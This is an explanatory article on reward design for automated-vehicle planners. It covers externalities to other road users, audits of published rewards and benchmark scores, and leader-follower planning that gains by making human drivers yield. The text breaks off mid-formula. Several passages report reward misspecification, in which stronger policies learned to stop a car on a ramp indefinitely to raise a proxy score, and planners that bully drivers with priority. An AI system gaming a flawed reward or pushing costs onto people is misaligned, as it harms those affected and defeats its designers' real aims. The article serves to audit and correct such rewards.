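# Self-interested and socially aware rewards for automated vehicles, and their costs to other road users

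## What a driving reward is and who can be left out of it

An automated vehicle is a car or truck in which software does some or all of the driving. The planner is the part of that software that chooses the vehicle's motion (when to brake, when to change lanes, how small a gap to accept). Some planners calculate a new trajectory many times a second, and others apply a policy, a learned rule that maps each situation to an action. Either way, a designer has to express "good driving" as something a computer can maximize, usually a single number called the reward. Engineers in planning and control often minimize a cost instead, which is the reward with its sign reversed.

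Automated vehicles share the road with human drivers, pedestrians and cyclists, so their actions affect those people's journeys as well as their passengers'. An ego-centric reward counts only the vehicle's own progress, comfort and safety, while a socially aware reward also counts what other road users gain or lose.

### From reward to behavior

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, give the standard definitions. A drive is a sequence of states $s$ (where everything is and how fast it is moving) and actions $a$. At each step the reward function $R$ assigns a number to the move from one state to the next, and the sum over the whole drive is its return:

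$$G = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

A policy's score is its average return over the drives it produces. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy with a high score by trial and error, mostly in simulators, because it needs far more experience than anyone could safely collect on real roads. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained one of their policies on the equivalent of 57 years of driving. This procedure does not by itself teach consideration for other road users. If two policies earn the same return, training favors neither, even if one is worse for the car behind.

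So the contents of $R$ matter a great deal. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sort the driving terms in published rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. Designers often combine them as a weighted sum:

$$r = w_{\text{safety}}\, r_{\text{safety}} + w_{\text{progress}}\, r_{\text{progress}} + w_{\text{comfort}}\, r_{\text{comfort}} + w_{\text{rules}}\, r_{\text{rules}}$$

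Recent systems follow this pattern. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward with nine terms, covering the goal, collisions, leaving the road, comfort, alignment with the lane, position in the lane, speed, reversing and elapsed time. The comfort term penalizes the vehicle's own harsh acceleration, but no term changes if another driver has to brake harshly. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) also uses a weighted sum, whose terms include collisions, leaving the road and comfort.

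### Costs that fall on other people

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on someone other than the party whose choice causes it. Driving often creates externalities. A car that pulls out may delay the driver behind it, force her to brake hard, or leave her with a shorter gap that raises her risk of a crash, even if none happens. A car that stops on a ramp or across a lane takes up space that others need. Knox and colleagues also include costs to the public body that maintains the roads, as well as pollution and effects on the climate.

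Delay is the easiest of these to put a number on. Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, do it by running a traffic simulation twice, once with a given automated vehicle $i$ and once without it, while everyone else keeps the same route and departure time. If $e_j$ is the travel time of vehicle $j$, the externality of vehicle $i$ is the time that all the others lose through its presence:

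$$m_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \left( e_j^{\text{with } i} - e_j^{\text{without } i} \right)$$

The vehicle's reward is then $r_i = -e_i - \beta m_i$. The reward is ego-centric when the weight $\beta$ is zero and socially aware when it is positive. In a simulation of the German city of Ingolstadt, where 40% of the vehicles were automated, other vehicles' travel times rose by 1.7% when the automated vehicles chose routes based only on their own travel time. The rise was 1.1% when the reward included the social term.

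That experiment is about route choice, where a driver can be delayed by a vehicle she never sees. Most work on driving rewards deals with closer encounters. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a definition of interaction that fits these encounters, in which two road users interact when the possibility that they will both want the same piece of road at the same time affects what they do. Merging onto a highway is the standard example.

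### A merge with three options

Suppose an automated vehicle is on a ramp that joins a busy highway. Its planner can cut in just ahead of an approaching human driver, slow a little and merge into a larger gap, or wait at the end of the ramp until the road is clear. The person who stands to lose is the follower, the driver directly behind the place the vehicle is moving into. Her delay is how much longer her drive takes than it would without the automated vehicle.

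| Option | Vehicle's own delay | Follower's delay | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in | 0 s | 4 s | 4 s |
| Merge into a larger gap | 2 s | 1 s | 3 s |
| Wait | 6 s | 0 s | 6 s |

An ego-centric reward that counts delay gives the three options 0, −2 and −6, so the planner cuts in. The reward leaves out the follower's four-second delay, so the planner would still cut in if that delay were forty seconds.

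Taking the larger gap gives the smallest total delay, while waiting is best for the follower. The delays alone don't settle which the vehicle should choose, since someone might reasonably hold that a driver already on the highway owes a merging car nothing, not even one second. But an ego-centric reward leaves out the follower's delay, so the question doesn't arise.

The usual extra terms do little to change the outcome. Some rewards include a bonus for keeping a safe time gap, but *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes this as the gap to the vehicle ahead, so the bonus does not cover the follower. In the rewards that Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed, traffic-rule terms mostly cover basics such as lane keeping and speed limits, and only occasionally right of way. Wang and colleagues point out that when a driver wants to change lanes in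 congested traffic, the traffic rules themselves forbid a collision but do not describe how drivers should cooperate or compete to create a gap.

### Obstacle, lever or person

Whether cutting in is even a live option depends on how the planner forecasts the follower, and planners differ in this.

The older approach treats other drivers as moving obstacles. The planner predicts their paths, takes the prediction as fixed and stays out of the way. Write $u_R$ for the vehicle's planned actions, $\hat{u}_H$ for the predicted actions of the human, and $C_R$ for the vehicle's cost. The planner then solves

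$$\min_{u_R} C_R(u_R, \hat{u}_H)$$

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, observed that this tends to produce defensive driving that other people find hard to read, and that it overlooks something true, namely that drivers react. They replaced the fixed forecast with a response $g(u_R)$, the actions that would suit the human best given what the vehicle does:

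$$\min_{u_R} C_R\big(u_R, g(u_R)\big)$$

The planner can now cause the human to brake. In a lane change that Sadigh and colleagues illustrate, the car that treats the human as an obstacle merges behind her, while the car that anticipates her braking merges ahead. Exploiting reactions in this way need not do harm. One of their planners learned to back up slightly at an intersection so that the human would go first. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, found this kind of planning more efficient than treating the human as a moving obstacle. In both formulas, however, $C_R$ is the vehicle's own cost, and the human matters only through her effect on it.

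A third kind of vehicle still predicts how other drivers will react to it, but its reward also accounts for how it affects them. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018) adds a courtesy term, a penalty for making another driver worse off than in a stated baseline. In the paper's simulated lane change, the selfish car leaves a small gap and the human driver brakes, while the most courteous version leaves enough room for her to hold her speed. *Interaction-aware Decision Making with Adaptive Strategies under Merging Scenarios* (2019) uses a cruder penalty, subtracting five points from the reward of any agent that makes another brake hard.

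The second kind of vehicle needs a better model of people than the first. The third also needs a different reward, which better prediction cannot provide.

### Better prediction, heavier burden on the reward

Better prediction can even make the follower worse off. Suppose the planner in the merge example has an ego-centric reward with a large collision penalty. If it predicts that the follower will hold her speed, it also predicts that cutting in would cause a crash, so it takes the larger gap and she loses one second. If a more accurate forecast includes her braking, the predicted crash disappears, cutting in becomes the best option, and she loses four seconds. The reward is the same in both cases, so she was protected only by the inaccuracy of the first forecast.

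Sun and colleagues argue that as a car's models of the world and the people in it improve, it becomes more important that its cost function captures what its designers actually want. Self-interested rewards did little damage while planners drove timidly, but recent work also pairs such rewards with more capable planners. *Driving is a Game* (2025) presents a planner that combines prediction with planning, and its reward has terms for distance, progress and comfort.

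Experiments support a related claim, that stronger optimization of a flawed reward tends to do more damage. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) simulated a highway merge in which the real aim was a short average commute but the reward counted average speed. Small neural networks let the automated car merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped it on the ramp permanently. Because the cars on the highway far outnumbered those on the ramp, average speed went up, but so did the average commute time. Across four simulated tasks, five of the nine flawed rewards they tried led to worse results on the real aim, so the pattern does not always hold. The merge reward was not ego-centric, since it counted every car's speed, but it failed because it left out the time people spend standing still.

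### What a collision penalty covers

Nearly all driving rewards penalize collisions, which can help protect other people. Abouelazm and colleagues give the simplest form of this safety term, a fixed negative number if the vehicle collides and zero otherwise. Some designers scale the penalty with speed. Sisask and colleagues use $-C(1 + 0.1v)$, where $v$ is the vehicle's speed in meters per second and $C$ sets how much a collision matters.

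The collision penalty provides real protection, and over many training runs it also discourages risky driving, since a policy that drives too close will sometimes crash. But it covers only contact with the automated vehicle. If the follower brakes in time to avoid that vehicle, the penalty is zero, however hard she brakes and even if the car behind runs into her.

One example is the reward used by Sisask and colleagues, which has a collision penalty but no term for yielding. They built 63 simulated scenes on a map of Tartu, Estonia, each with one car on a main road and another behind a give-way line on a side road. The cars would have collided if both had held their speed. There were no collisions, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way even though it had priority. When the experimenters hid the line, the yielding changed in only one scene, so the policy apparently wasn't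 using it.

The same policy drove both cars, so no person lost the right of way in this test, and each car could rely on the other to react as it would. A human driver on the main road might not brake. The policy stopped for pedestrians waiting at a crosswalk in 39% of 64 scenes. When a pedestrian was already crossing, it drove over the crosswalk in front of them in 15% of cases.

### Waiting has external costs too

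A considerate vehicle doesn't always wait, because waiting can delay other people more than cutting in. The table above shows no delay to the follower when the automated vehicle waits, but it counts only that one other person. If two cars are behind the automated vehicle on the ramp, a six-second wait may delay each of them by six seconds, for a total of twelve, compared with four for cutting in. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes the extreme case, again in a simulated merge with average speed as the reward. The automated car stops on the ramp indefinitely, and the commutes of the drivers stuck behind it lengthen without limit.

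Overcaution can also come from the forecast. Distelzweig and colleagues tested a planner that checks its options against fixed predictions of other vehicles' movements. In dense, interactive scenes, its score fell once it looked more than about a second ahead. They argue, and it seems right, that a long forecast in which nobody reacts makes too many openings look closed. Two cautious vehicles can also block each other. In some of Sisask and colleagues' simulated routes, their car pulled out to pass another and braked for an oncoming vehicle, which also braked, and neither moved again.

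A vehicle that hesitates can harm other road users even if it eventually goes. Wang and colleagues warn that a car wavering between yielding and passing confuses the people around it and can cause accidents or jams. *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* notes that drivers can annoy others by being too conservative as well as by being too aggressive. A designer who responds to the merge by heavily penalizing only the follower's delay may simply shift the loss from drivers on the highway to those on the ramp.

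## Checking whether a reward ignores other road users

A designer can check what a reward leaves out before using it for training. This takes only the reward's formula, or preferably its code, and a few imagined drives.

1. List everyone the vehicle can affect and what each of them can lose. At the merge, these people are the follower, the driver behind her, anyone queuing on the ramp, and nearby pedestrians and cyclists. They can lose time, have to brake hard, end up with a smaller safety margin, or suffer a collision.
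2. For each loss, find the term in the reward that changes when the loss grows. The name of a term is a poor guide, since "comfort" usually means the comfort of the vehicle's own passengers.
3. Compare two drives in which the vehicle makes equal progress and hits nobody, but in one of which it forces another driver to brake hard. If both earn the same return, the reward leaves that harm out.

For the first step, Knox and colleagues offer a longer list of people and organizations with a stake in how the vehicle drives, including nearby residents, regulators and ride-sharing companies. They expect the right weight for each to vary by manufacturer and region, so a list drawn up for one city may not suit another.

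### The two-drive comparison

The third step adapts a more general check by Knox and colleagues, that a reward should rank drives as people do. Write $\tau_A \prec \tau_B$ if people consider drive A worse than drive B, and $G$ for the return. The reward should then satisfy

$$\tau_A \prec \tau_B \iff G(\tau_A) < G(\tau_B)$$

A reward is flawed if it ranks even one pair of drives differently than people do, and the flaw is probably serious if people strongly prefer one of the two. Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Presumably everyone prefers the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards they could evaluate gave the crash a higher return.

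For hard braking, the easiest pair of drives to build keeps the automated vehicle's motion the same and changes only the following driver's. In one drive she is close behind and brakes at 6 m/s², and in the other she is far enough back to hold her speed. Any reward term that depends only on the automated vehicle's motion has the same value in both drives, so a difference in return can only come from a term that depends on her.

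That pair tests the formula, but the planner doesn't choose where the follower is. Another useful pair would start from the same traffic and have the vehicle merge just ahead of her in one case and just behind her in the other, reaching the same red light at the same time in both. People should also agree on how to judge the pair. If the follower sped up to close the gap, they may disagree about whether the merging car did anything wrong.

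A reward can pass this test and still give the harm a trivial weight, so the size of the difference matters too. For example, Knox and colleagues describe an early reward for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, that gives 1 point per meter of progress and deducts 0.00002 points for total collision damage. That deduction equals the reward for 0.02 millimeters of progress. A crash also ends the drive, so the vehicle loses the points it would have earned later. But a vehicle that crashes halfway along a one-kilometer route still earns about 501 points, compared with none for staying parked.

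### What published rewards left out

Knox and colleagues surveyed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, published from 2017 to 2020, mostly in leading robotics and machine learning venues. They reconstructed the full reward for ten of them, which took a lot of correspondence because only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, time steps and conditions for ending a drive. Anyone auditing a reward from a paper alone will run into the same missing details.

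One of their eight checks looks for missing attributes, outcomes that matter but that no term in the reward measures. Following an earlier AI safety paper by Amodei and others, they say that leaving out an attribute "implicitly expresses indifference" to it. Their example is a reward for progress with no term for the passengers' experience, which can produce sharp acceleration and braking. The same reasoning applies to a reward with no term for the people in the car behind.

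They treat a missing attribute as a warning that calls for a closer look, and a wrong ranking of two drives as a definite flaw. That seems right, because a reward for an empty test track doesn't need a term for drivers behind the car, and sometimes another term happens to protect the same people.

Knox and colleagues do not say how many rewards have a term for other road users' welfare, but their appendix gives enough detail to count them.

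| What the reward responds to | Rewards, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Another road user's delay | 0 |
| Another road user's braking or comfort | 0 |
| Distance to the nearest vehicle | 1 |
| Collisions | 8 |

The two rewards without a collision penalty come from a racing game and from a highway task in which collisions were apparently impossible. One of the other eight penalizes collisions only through a general penalty for ending the drive early. Only one reward deducts more for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian than for hitting a tree or pole. Two rewards also penalize driving on the sidewalk, which gives pedestrians some protection.

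The distance term adds 0.02 points per meter of longitudinal distance to the nearest vehicle and 0.1 per meter of lateral distance, within a range of 20 meters. This protects the driver behind if hers is the nearest vehicle, but if the car ahead is nearer, the gap left for her doesn't affect the reward. Another reward gives 0.5 points for overtaking and deducts 0.25 for changing lanes, so a pass with one lane change adds a net 0.25 points whether or not the other driver has to brake.

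The appendix has only partial notes on the remaining nine publications, so the zeros in the table apply to ten rewards, not all 19. One of the other nine rewards penalizes getting close to other vehicles. Another penalizes hesitating at a stop sign when it is the vehicle's turn, and this penalty would help the drivers waiting behind.

The collision penalties were also weak, though they were almost the only protection the rewards gave other people. Knox and colleagues calculated the crash rate at which driving and staying parked would earn the same return. For the strictest reward, that rate was about one crash per kilometer, 2,000 times their rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the US.

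### Auditing newer rewards and scores

Those rewards are several years old and come from research, so they are weak evidence of what companies use now. The same audit works on newer examples, including benchmark scores, which affect what developers try to improve even if nobody trains on them directly.

BehaviorBench, the benchmark that Distelzweig and colleagues published with the nine-term reward described earlier, gives each drive the score

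$$(1-F)(1-O)\,D\,(0.2\,C + 0.5\,A + 0.3\,M)$$

Here $F$ is 1 if the vehicle causes a collision, $O$ is 1 if it leaves the road, and $D$ is 1 if it reaches its goal. Any collision ends the drive, so $D$ is 0 even if the other driver was to blame. $C$, $A$ and $M$ run from 0 to 1 and measure comfort, alignment with the lane and position within it. $C$ uses only the vehicle's own acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). With $C$ and $A$ at 1 and $M$ at 0.9, the vehicle scores 0.97 whether the driver behind holds her speed or brakes at 6 m/s².

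NAVSIM is a benchmark that scores a planned trajectory over four seconds. *S2Planner* (2026) gives the formula for its first version:

$$\text{PDMS} = NC \cdot DAC \cdot \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

$NC$ stands for no at-fault collision, $DAC$ for staying on drivable ground, $EP$ for progress and $C$ for comfort. $TTC$ comes closest to covering the follower. According to *FPD-Drive* (2026), $TTC$ depends on whether the time to a collision with any other vehicle stays above a fixed threshold. The vehicle could therefore lose five twelfths of its score for a very tight merge. But the score doesn't change if the follower brakes hard and early enough to keep the time above the threshold.

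The second version adds terms for traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping, but none for other people's losses. It also waives a penalty if the human driver in the recording broke the same rule (*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, 2026).

A reward by Bin Mohaya and Seiler (2026), in *Partial Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe Multi-Agent Control*, does much better. It is for a simulated highway merge with 16 vehicles, all automated, and at each step of 0.1 seconds it equals

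$$r = -40\,N_{\text{col}} + 0.5\,\bar v_{\text{hwy}} + 0.9\,\bar v_{\text{ramp}} - T_{\text{wait}} + N_{\text{goal}} - \sum_i \left( 3\,\frac{|v_i - v_i^*|}{v_i^*} + 0.00001\,f_i + 0.01\,|a_i| \right)$$

The terms before the sum measure collisions, mean speeds on the highway and the ramp, time vehicles spend below a minimum speed, and arrivals. The sum covers each vehicle's departure from its desired speed $v_i^*$, its fuel use $f_i$ and its acceleration $a_i$. The waiting term and the separate mean for the ramp should help prevent the failure Pan and colleagues found, where a reward for average speed led a car to stop on the ramp.

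Suppose eight vehicles are on the highway, each with a desired speed of 10 m/s, and the follower has slowed to 6 m/s while braking at 6 m/s². The highway's mean speed is then 0.5 m/s lower, which reduces the reward by 0.25 points. The follower's own speed term reduces it by another 1.2 points and her acceleration term by 0.06, so the reward for that step is 1.51 points lower, ignoring fuel. This reward passes the two-drive test.

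The table compares the three, assuming that the follower is one of the automated vehicles in the last column.

| Loss | BehaviorBench score | NAVSIM score, first version | Bin Mohaya and Seiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower's delay | No term | No term | Mean speed, waiting time, her own speed |
| Follower's hard braking | No term | No term | Her own acceleration |
| Short gap ahead of the follower | No term | Time to collision, pass or fail | No term |
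| Collision with the automated vehicle | Every collision, since it ends the drive | Only if at fault | Every collision |
| Collision between the follower and the car behind her | No term | No term | Every collision |

The last column shows two weaknesses. First, the acceleration term penalizes hard and gentle braking equally if the total loss of speed is the same. Losing 6 m/s takes ten steps at 6 m/s² and thirty steps at 2 m/s², but the penalty is 0.6 points in both cases. Squaring the acceleration would make the penalty for the harder braking three times as large as for the gentler braking.

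The other weakness would appear in mixed traffic, which Bin Mohaya and Seiler leave to future work. If the follower were human and the sum still covered only automated vehicles, the follower's loss would count for 0.25 points instead of 1.51, because it would enter only through the highway's mean speed. With eighty vehicles on the highway, the loss would count for 0.025 points.

A reward described as "collective" may not directly count every road user. *Hybrid Differential Reward* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an objective based on collective performance on a road that automated vehicles share with human drivers, but the objective adds up rewards only for the vehicles under the system's control. It has no separate term for a human driver's delay.

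Even a term that depends on other drivers can reward a vehicle for slowing them down. Bench2Drive, another benchmark, reports efficiency, which *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes as the vehicle's speed as a percentage of surrounding traffic's speed. If a vehicle holds 10 m/s while its merge slows the cars around it from 10 to 8 m/s, its efficiency rises from 100% to 125%.

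Some benchmarks do score harm to others, within narrow limits. *HABIT* (2025) estimates the probability that a pedestrian suffers a serious injury when struck at speed $v$, in meters per second:

$$P(v) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,3.164 - 0.288v}}$$

This gives 15% at 5 m/s and 43% at 10 m/s, but it counts only harm from contact. *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) penalizes a vehicle for honking at medical staff or traffic police, which is a harm without contact.

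### Why replayed traffic hides the harm

The benchmark can be part of the problem as well as the reward formula, because many benchmarks test planners in traffic that cannot react. *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) describes the two modes of nuPlan, a benchmark built from real driving logs. In the non-reactive mode, other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the automated vehicle does. In the reactive mode, a simple formula called the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) makes each car speed up toward a desired speed and slow down as it nears the car ahead. The first version of NAVSIM, another benchmark, uses only recorded motion.

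Suppose a planner merges in front of a follower who, in the recording, drove at a steady 25 m/s on an open road. In the replay she still drives at 25 m/s and never brakes, so either the automated vehicle gets out of her way in time or her car hits it from behind. Adding a reward term for her braking would not help, because it would measure only her braking in the recording, whatever the planner did.

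Replay can also hide the delay that a cautious vehicle causes to drivers behind it. *OnCue* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) inserts pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles that emerge from behind other traffic, while the background traffic moves as recorded. Training one planner on safe responses to these hazards cut its collisions with them by 54.8 percentage points in tests where braking or swerving in time was possible. But when the hazard was absent, the vehicle covered 12.7 meters less over eight seconds, an average of about 1.6 m/s slower. On a real road, drivers behind it might have had to slow down too, but the replayed vehicles couldn't respond to it.

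### Blame for being hit from behind

Benchmarks usually excuse the automated vehicle when a recorded car hits it from behind, because it may only have driven a little slower than the human driver it replaced. But this rule can also discard the only remaining evidence that a merge was harmful.

*ReactBench-AD* (2026) largely follows NAVSIM's rules. The vehicle is not at fault if the other road user's center is more than 150 degrees from the direction the vehicle is facing, unless the vehicle is reversing. A moving vehicle is always at fault for sideways contact with a pedestrian or cyclist, which is stricter than NAVSIM's rule. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) assigns fault only if the other vehicle is in front and the agent is moving toward it, so a car that cuts in and gets hit from behind is never at fault.

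Distelzweig and colleagues have a better rule for merges. In BehaviorBench, the automated vehicle is at fault for a rear collision if it is changing lanes at the time, which means overlapping two lanes and drifting sideways. If it straightens out and the vehicle behind hits it a second later, the automated vehicle is not at fault. It still scores zero because the crash keeps it from reaching its goal, but the crash does not count toward the separately reported at-fault collision rate.

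### Reactive traffic is not enough

Making the other cars react can, by itself, make a bad merge score better. In BehaviorBench, the vehicle's score drops to zero if a replayed follower hits it. A reactive follower brakes and avoids the collision, and the vehicle can then get full marks because no term measures the follower's braking.

In BehaviorBench's busiest scenes, a policy trained by self-play (driving among copies of itself) scored 38.8 with replayed traffic, 46.7 with IDM traffic and 59.5 when the same policy drove the other cars. Distelzweig and colleagues attribute the differences to the policy's adaptation to familiar partners. Some of the gain may also come from the other cars braking for it, but the score doesn't distinguish between these effects.

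Test scores also depend a good deal on the model of other drivers. *CaRL* (2025) reports that the human driver's own recorded route scored 93.5 on nuPlan with replayed traffic and 80.3 with IDM traffic. The driving was the same in both tests, but a recorded driver can't respond to traffic that now behaves differently, so part of the drop probably comes from the test itself.

*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaces IDM with drivers learned from data, partly because an IDM car responds only to the car directly ahead and reacts late in complicated traffic. To save computation, it lets only some of the surrounding vehicles react, chosen by closeness, relative speed and difference in heading, and replays the rest. A follower traveling in the same direction at the same speed scores nothing on the last two, so she may stay on her recorded path unless she is very close. The benchmark's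 two additional metrics still measure only the automated vehicle's performance.

NAVSIM's second version also has reactive traffic, in a stage that continues each scene from new starting points. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) reports 5,462 such continuations of 450 original scenes. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested this approach on 83 planners and found that its scores correlate strongly with nuPlan's. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), nuPlan's score combines the vehicle's own progress, comfort, violations and time to collision, so the correlation is not evidence that either score measures what other drivers lose.

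The missing measurements would not be hard to make, because the simulator already has to calculate the neighbors' motion at every step. A designer could run the two merges in reactive traffic and record each neighbor's hardest braking, delay and smallest gap next to the planner's score. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) already counts collisions between other vehicles and checks their accelerations after the automated vehicle leaves its recorded path, though it uses these measurements to grade the simulator.

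## Testing whether a planner gains by pushing human drivers to yield

A planner that predicts how people react may gain by making them yield, since a driver who brakes leaves room for the automated vehicle. A designer should therefore find out how much of the planner's reward comes from making people yield, and what those people lose by yielding.

Influence is a change in another driver's behavior that the planner causes and that raises the planner's own reward. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) defines it similarly, requiring that the new plan earn more reward than the vehicle's original plan and that the human drive differently because of it. Influence can be harmless or even help the other driver. Bullying is influence in which the planner gains by imposing a loss on someone who had priority or had no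 safe choice but to yield.

### How leader-follower planning works

Much of the research on influence uses leader-follower planning, which game theorists call a Stackelberg game. The automated vehicle leads by moving first and the human driver follows by responding, whatever their positions on the road.

1. The planner considers a plan for the next few moments.
2. It predicts the human's best response, meaning the actions that would earn her the most reward given that plan.
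3. It calculates the vehicle's own reward if both of them act this way.
4. It compares other plans in the same way, picks the one with the highest reward, carries out the first step and starts again.

Write $x$ for the current state, $u_R$ and $u_H$ for the actions of the vehicle and the human, and $R_R$ and $R_H$ for their total rewards over the plan. The planner solves one optimization inside another:

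$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(x, u_R, u_H^*(x, u_R)\big)$$

$$u_H^*(x, u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x, u_R, u_H)$$

In the merge example, suppose the follower and the vehicle each lose one point per second of their own delay and 100 points for a crash. Only the follower loses 10 points for driving uncomfortably close to the car ahead.

| Vehicle's plan | Her reward if she slows | Her reward if she holds her speed | Predicted response | Vehicle's reward |
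|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in | −4 | −100 | Slows | 0 |
| Merge into a larger gap | −1 | −10 | Slows | −2 |
| Wait | No need to slow | 0 | Holds her speed | −6 |

The planner cuts in because it predicts that the human driver will brake rather than crash. It uses her reward only to predict what she will do.

Raising the vehicle's collision penalty doesn't change its choice, because the planner predicts no collision. The penalty matters once the planner includes a probability $p$ that she won't brake. Cutting in then has an expected reward of $-100p$, which is worse than taking the larger gap if $p$ is above 2%. Doubling the penalty lowers that threshold to 1%.

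Real plans involve continuous steering and acceleration, so the planner can't list every option. It starts from one plan and makes small changes that raise the reward. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, splits the effect of a small change into two parts:

$$\frac{dR_R}{du_R} = \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_R} + \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_H}\,\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R}$$

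The first term is what the vehicle gains if the human's actions stay the same. The second is what it gains by changing them, so this is where influence enters the calculation. Without the second term, the planner would treat her as a moving obstacle. To calculate how her response shifts, Sadigh uses the fact that a small change in her actions cannot improve her reward when she is already at her best response:

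$$\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R} = -\left[\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H^2}\right]^{-1} \frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H\,\partial u_R}$$

For a small example, let $c$ measure how sharply the vehicle cuts in and $b$ how hard the human driver brakes, and let her reward be $-\tfrac{1}{2}b^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(c-b)^2$. She dislikes both braking and braking too little for the situation. Her best response is $b = c/2$, so each extra unit of sharpness produces half a unit of braking, which matches the slope given by the formula. A planner that benefits from her braking will therefore cut in more sharply.

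Sadigh chose this model partly because a full game, in which each side tries to outguess the other, takes too much computation, and people don't solve games while driving. The simpler model assumes the driver can foresee the vehicle's plan over a short period and responds sensibly to it. Sadigh acknowledges it would not work well in adversarial situations. It would also give the planner wrong predictions if the driver hadn't noticed the vehicle.

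### What the first planner learned to do

The 2016 planner by Sadigh and colleagues needed an estimate of $R_H$. They recorded one person driving in a simulator among automated cars that followed fixed routes. They then used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward that would explain observed behavior. According to Sadigh, the human's reward was a weighted sum of five features: distance from the edges of the road, distance from the middle of the lane, speed relative to the limit, heading along the road, and closeness to the automated car. The method treats a sequence of actions as more likely the more reward it earns,

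$$P(u_H \mid x, w) \propto e^{R_H(x, u_R, u_H)}$$

and chooses the weights $w$ that make the recorded driving most likely. None of the five features describes right of way, so this model of the human cannot show the planner when it is taking someone's priority.

The experiment used three situations. In the control condition, the automated car's reward covered only avoiding collisions and driving fast. In the experimental condition, the reward also included a term for a particular effect on the human. Ten people with at least two years of driving experience drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals.

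| Effect the added term rewarded | Maneuver the planner found | Result with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Human drives more slowly | Merges in front of her | Lower squared speed, $F(1,160)=228.54$ |
| Human moves left or right | Blocks two lanes so that she uses the third | Moved in the rewarded direction, $F(2,227)=55.58$ |
| Human crosses an intersection first | Backs up slightly | More people went first, $\chi^2(1,129)=106.41$ |

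All three results have $p < 0.0001$, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The drivers did not react exactly as the planner predicted, but their reactions went in the intended direction.

In all three cases, the researchers rewarded the effect on the human but did not program maneuvers such as backing up. A fourth case, in which the car was rewarded for reaching its destination quickly, is more relevant to judging an ego-centric reward. Sadigh and colleagues report that the car merged in front of a human driver, slowing the driver as a side effect. But this driver was simulated and behaved as the planner's model assumed, while the study with ten people tested the explicitly rewarded effects.

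In the first situation, the control condition, the car was rewarded for speed and avoiding collisions, and it let the human drive on uninterrupted. An ego-centric reward leads the car to influence another driver only when it can gain from that driver's reaction, so a designer has to test situations where the car and the driver want the same space.

### When people meet the same car again and again

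A driver who brakes the first time a car cuts in may not do so the tenth time. Sagheb and colleagues tested this with 45 people online and 10 in a driving simulator. Each person had 36 encounters with an automated car: 12 on a highway, 12 at an intersection and 12 at a roundabout. The online participants watched an animation of the start of each encounter, then chose from a menu whether to yield or pass. Those in the simulator first practiced without the automated car until they reached expert scores, so that later improvement would not just reflect better driving.

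The car used leader-follower planning with this reward, where $v_H$ is the human's speed:

$$r_R = -v_H - 10 \cdot \mathbf{1}\{\text{collision}\}$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if there is a collision and 0 otherwise. The formula leaves out the car's own progress, so the car was rewarded only for slowing the human without a crash. Sagheb and colleagues describe the aim as keeping human drivers at a safe speed. But the formula contains no speed limit, so the car would get a higher reward for stopping a careful driver than for slowing a reckless one to the limit. Penalizing only the speed above the limit would match the stated aim better.

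The car slowed people at first, but the effect faded. By the last encounter, online participants chose to pass significantly more often than in the first ($Z=-5.798$, $p<0.001$), and drivers in the simulator covered significantly more distance ($t(29)=-5.952$, $p<0.001$). Some had learned to anticipate the car and avoid it.

At the roundabout, by contrast, online participants rarely yielded even at the start, and the change over time was not statistically significant ($p=0.248$). Sagheb and colleagues suggest that participants may have thought they had the right of way. If so, a planner that ignores right of way may predict people's responses badly as well as treat them unfairly.

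Few drivers would meet the same automated car 36 times in a row, and losing a point in a simulator is not the same as being in danger on a highway. But drivers across a city could learn the same lesson from thousands of cars running the same software. An evaluation that covers only a few encounters could overstate the planner's long-term gains.

### Planning for people who adapt

Sagheb and colleagues responded with a planner that predicts how people will adapt. Its model has three parts:

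$$a_H = \pi_H(s, z)$$

$$z' = g_s(s, a_R, a_H, z, \phi)$$

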